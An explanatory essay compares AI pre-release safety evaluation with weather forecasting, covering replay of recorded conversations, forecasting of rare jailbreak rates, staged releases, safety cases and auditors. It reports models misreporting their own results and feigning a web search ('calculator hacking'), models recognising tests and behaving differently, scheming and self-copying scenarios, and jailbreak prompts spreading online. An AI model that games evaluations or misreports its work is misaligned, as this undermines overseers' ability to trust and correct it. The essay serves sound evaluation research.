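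| It deceives users in fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies | A judgement of each reply in a huge sample | Weeks after release, usually with another model as judge |
| It won't help anyone to build a biological weapon | An attack | Nobody can accept waiting for it |
| It won't escape its developer's control | Loss of control | Nobody can accept waiting for it |

Software tests are quick, but they check only what their writer thought of. If a developer also trains the model to pass tests, the model may write code that passes without doing its job, much as weather models trained on squared error score well by blurring storms.

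Questions about future events are the closest match to weather forecasting, because events determine the answers and no model can have seen them beforehand. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots (programs built on AI models). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 1.25 in spring 2026 and 20 in the second quarter of 2025.

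The summer result's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 6 points in the bots' favour to 6.5 in the professionals'. Metaculus would need about 40 times as many questions to detect a real lead of 1 point. The professionals answered only 99 questions in the spring round, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, whereas a weather service can score thousands of forecasts a day. The comparison is good evidence that the bots have improved a lot since 2025, but it can't show which group is better now.

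The choice of baseline matters as much for AI as it does for weather. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026 it published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A later analysis, *The Copier Line*, used a different baseline, the market price that forecasters saw alongside some of the questions. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so a model can match the best people without improving on a publicly available number.

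### Work that people have to grade

Most tasks that people want frontier AI to do have no outcome as clear as an election result. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff grade the results by the standard they apply to employees, and a score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task.

In October 2026 the best two models scored 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these empty results as a key finding about the models. An automatic check of whether the experiment ran and produced a report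 could easily have missed this mistake.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer versions of the two leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. The index was therefore a poor substitute for grading the work. The models also ranked their own output above better human work, which is a reason not to let them do the grading.

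Hand grading keeps samples small. For its Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety has people compare AI work on 240 freelance projects with work by paid professionals. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best AI agent when the index began. The sample is large enough to show that progress but too small to rank Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) above GPT-5.5 (6.3%) with much confidence, because the difference is only about five projects.

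Some research tasks have a measurable result but are expensive to run. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise", so a developer should not accept a model's own account of how well it did.

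### Replaying recorded conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method used at OpenAI that is the nearest equivalent of a weather service's parallel run. The researchers took real conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as sexual content or lying about using a tool.

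The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is public, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations and compare the two rates. They did this for four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, but they had improved the forecasting method after the release. Earthquake forecasters would probably call this a pseudo-prospective test.

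When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's existing tests, which use conversations that had led earlier models to misbehave, cover only banned content such as sexual material. Of the 13 changes this large that both methods covered, replay got the direction right for 12 and the existing tests for 7.

The replay forecasts did less well against the simplest baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, just as a simple weather baseline assumes that tomorrow will be like today.

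| GPT-5.4 behaviours | Replay forecast closer than the baseline |
|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |
| All | 11 of 20 |

Replay was no better than this baseline overall on the score the researchers had chosen in advance. It did better on the large changes, which a developer most needs to know about. But nobody knows before release which rates will change. Picking those cases afterwards creates the forecaster's dilemma again, because it favours any method that predicts big changes.

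The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the software used for the replay and the software that serves ChatGPT's users. Without those differences, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Kwong and colleagues' kidney model failed for a similar reason when the image format changed.

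The comparison also lacks an independent measurement, such as a thermometer reading, because the same AI grader produces both the forecast and the "actual" rate. A fault in the grader can therefore affect both and go unnoticed. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 replies are deceptive, and the grader catches all of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of honest replies. It will report about 110 cases. If the next model deceives users twice as often, the grader will report about 120, a rise of only 9%. Weather services have a milder form of this problem when they score a model against an analysis that shares its errors. A similar remedy is for people to check a random sample of both the flagged and the unflagged replies.

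### Agents can't be tested silently

Replay suits conversations better than agents, which are models that act through software tools. A silent trial leaves a patient's care unchanged, but an agent's next step depends on what its last step did. If the agent deletes a file, the test has to show the file as missing from then on. Running an unreleased agent on live systems would give realistic results, but it could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

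Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They drew on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. They then tested whether a third model could distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

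This is encouraging, but one model could have missed a difference that matters. A weather service would also want the forecast rates checked after release, across many kinds of agent work and outside the developer's organization.

### A one-in-a-million behaviour

Replay and ordinary tests are both weak on very rare failures. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous reply to one query in a million. The chance that a test of 10,000 typical prompts will include at least one such reply is

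$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

If users send 100 million queries a day, the number of dangerous replies to expect is

$$10^{8} \times 10^{-6} = 100 \text{ a day}$$

The developer would probably see no failures in testing and then have 100 on the first day. By the $3/n$ rule from aviation, it would need to test about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

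Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to get more out of a small test. A model's replies vary, so a prompt that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. Instead of recording whether each prompt worked, they measured the probability that it would. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, their method assumes that for large $n$

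$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose that the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third, and it should keep falling by a third:

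| Prompts | Probability for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

None of the 1,000 test prompts is likely to have produced the behaviour on a single try, but the trend gives a warning anyway.

The researchers tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings the figure was 72%, and the method underestimated the danger about a third of the time. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, although a model may act differently when it has real choices.

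A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but a forecast that accurate can still distinguish a behaviour that will appear once a year from one that will appear every day. However, the forecast is sensitive to those few worst prompts. In the example, if the probability for the worst of the 1,000 prompts were about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, while going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million queries requires a factor of 100,000.

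Developers can also find rare failures by oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, as Williams and colleagues suggest. If a failure occurs in one in a million conversations, and 90% of cases fall in the 1% of conversations that concern risky subjects, then 100,000 of those risky conversations should contain about nine failures. The same number of conversations drawn at random would contain 0.1 on average. Multiplying the failure rate in the risky group by 1% gives that group's contribution to the overall rate. The method misses the other 10% of failures, and it depends on the developer knowing which subjects are risky.

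### Releasing a model in stages

Weather services limit the damage from undiscovered faults by adding a new model before they retire an old one. AI developers can do something similar by giving a new model to a few users first. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that some organisations would get the model on the first day and paying ChatGPT users within days.

A few days is much less than ECMWF's four weeks, but a popular model handles many queries in that time. If the first customers sent a million queries a day, three days would give the 3 million needed for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure. But the developer learns from a failure only if somebody recognises it. Businesses with a contract also differ from the public, and may not include the people most likely to misuse a model.

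Random selection would solve part of this. If a developer gave the new model to 1% of users, chosen at random, and kept the others on the old one, it could compare the two groups directly, as hospitals can when they introduce a model. It could also copy the rules that let twin-engine airliners fly further from an airport as their record grew. Before release, the developer would state which minor failures it will count, how many it will accept at each stage and what would make it withdraw the model. Without such limits, a staged release mostly spreads the load on the computers. A staged release also works only while the developer can withdraw the model, which it can't do after publishing it for anyone to download.

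### Models that recognise a test

Unlike storms, AI models can often detect when someone is testing them, and some then behave differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, write that this ability has already affected the results of behavioural tests.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise. They showed records of GPT-5.2 at work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that it treated the task as a possible test.

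| Source of the record | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99% | 26.8% |

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Testing would then give a misbehaviour rate of 0.01%, a hundred times too low. Running more tests of the same kind would not correct the error, but it would make the developer more confident in the wrong rate.

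Replay avoids most of the clues that reveal a test because the conversations are real, but it can include only situations that users have already created. The most worrying ones, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another computer, rarely occur in recorded chats. Developers have to invent them, and invented situations are the ones that models recognise as tests. Counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a possible test also works only while models put such remarks in their written reasoning. Low rates are reassuring today but may become less so with later models.

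### Users, tasks and models keep changing

People who want to misuse a model adapt to its defences. Jones and colleagues did not study this, and assumed the prompts used after release would resemble those in the test. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, so that the forecast for 100 million daily queries is 100 dangerous replies. If somebody posts one of these prompts online, one query in 10,000 copies it, and half the copies work, the same model will produce 5,000 dangerous replies a day, even though the forecast was right for the prompts it covered.

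The range of tasks also changes. A weather service knows it will still be forecasting temperature, wind and rain next year, but a more capable AI model attracts new uses, and new tools let it do things that don't appear in any earlier conversation. Tests can also become too easy to measure further gains. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark. A successor can't score higher, so the benchmark can't show whether the successor is more dangerous.

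Models also change faster than people can evaluate them. Hong and colleagues published results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on 26 October 2026, and by November Epoch was reporting on Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Even a model with the same name can change, because developers edit the instructions it receives with every conversation. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical unwanted behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. A good result is therefore evidence about one version with one set of instructions. DWD's forecasters had six months with AICON before it became operational, and few AI models stay unchanged for that long.

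### Who holds the data?

Anyone can check a rain forecast against public station records, but the best evidence about an AI model is in private conversations that only the developer can read. Even the OpenAI researchers used only some of these conversations, leaving out those from business customers, those with attached files and those from users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

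OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use public data to predict how often models show unwanted behaviour in real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had newer models continue about 100,000 conversations from WildChat. This collection holds about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. The predicted rates were within a factor of about three of the real ones on average, which is surprisingly good for chats that were two to three years old. For the six behaviours most closely connected with agents, however, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others.

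An outside group can therefore roughly estimate how a model behaves in conversation, but not how it behaves as an agent, where the risks are growing. The check on WildChat also came from OpenAI, because nobody else could see the real rates. When Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to rank 15 models from four companies, they admitted that the model might be "marking its own homework". A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

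### What can stand in for a missing outcome?

For the most serious claims, developers need evidence they can gather without waiting for a disaster. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators in industries such as nuclear power have written safety cases for decades, and these are closely related to aviation's design assurance.

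A safety case breaks a claim that nobody can check directly into smaller, testable claims. For example, the claim that a model won't help anyone to build a biological weapon might rest on the claims that beginners do no better on related laboratory tasks with the model than without it, that filters stop dangerous replies, and that staff close the accounts of people who keep trying to get them. A developer can test the first with a randomised trial and the others by paying experts to try to get past the defences.

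The weak point of a safety case is how it combines safeguards, because they may fail together. Suppose 100 dangerous replies a day reach a filter that stops 99% of them, leaving one. A second filter that also stopped 99%, and failed independently, would let one through every 100 days. If it instead missed half of what the first one missed, one would get through every two days. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to voting between separately written programs. A safety case also cannot show that it covers every route to disaster. It is most useful for exposing assumptions so that critics can challenge them before release.

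Incident reports can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought of. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often a model fails, because it also depends on how many people use the model and whether they notice the failures. If reports double from 20 to 40 a month while use triples, the number of reports per query falls by a third. A regulator should ask for usage figures along with the reports.

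### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Outside auditors could see private data without publishing it. In the United States, six companies have agreed with the White House to hire them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates, which put into practice an accord from September 2026:

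| By the end of | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | To set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | To engage an auditor from outside the company |
| December 2026 | To publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards |
| January 2027 | To try to have a committee of independent directors check that it is complying |

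The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Government oversight has a similar weakness. Staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

An auditor could still do a lot with methods that weather and epidemic forecasters already use. Before each release, the developer would give the auditor its forecast rate for every unwanted behaviour it tracks, along with the exact grader it will use. After release, the auditor would draw its own random sample of conversations, have people check the grader on some of them, and publish the forecasts beside the results and the previous model's rates. The OpenAI researchers want something like this, and wrote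 in a forum post, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards".

If regulators could block a release because of a high forecast, developers would have a reason to forecast low, so regulators would also need to penalize low forecasts that proved wrong. The record would also be incomplete, as a doctor's record of X-rays is, because when a developer holds back a model over a bad forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. When a forecast leads the developer to fix a fault, that forecast will look too high because the fault is gone, so the auditor should score a new forecast for the version that people use.
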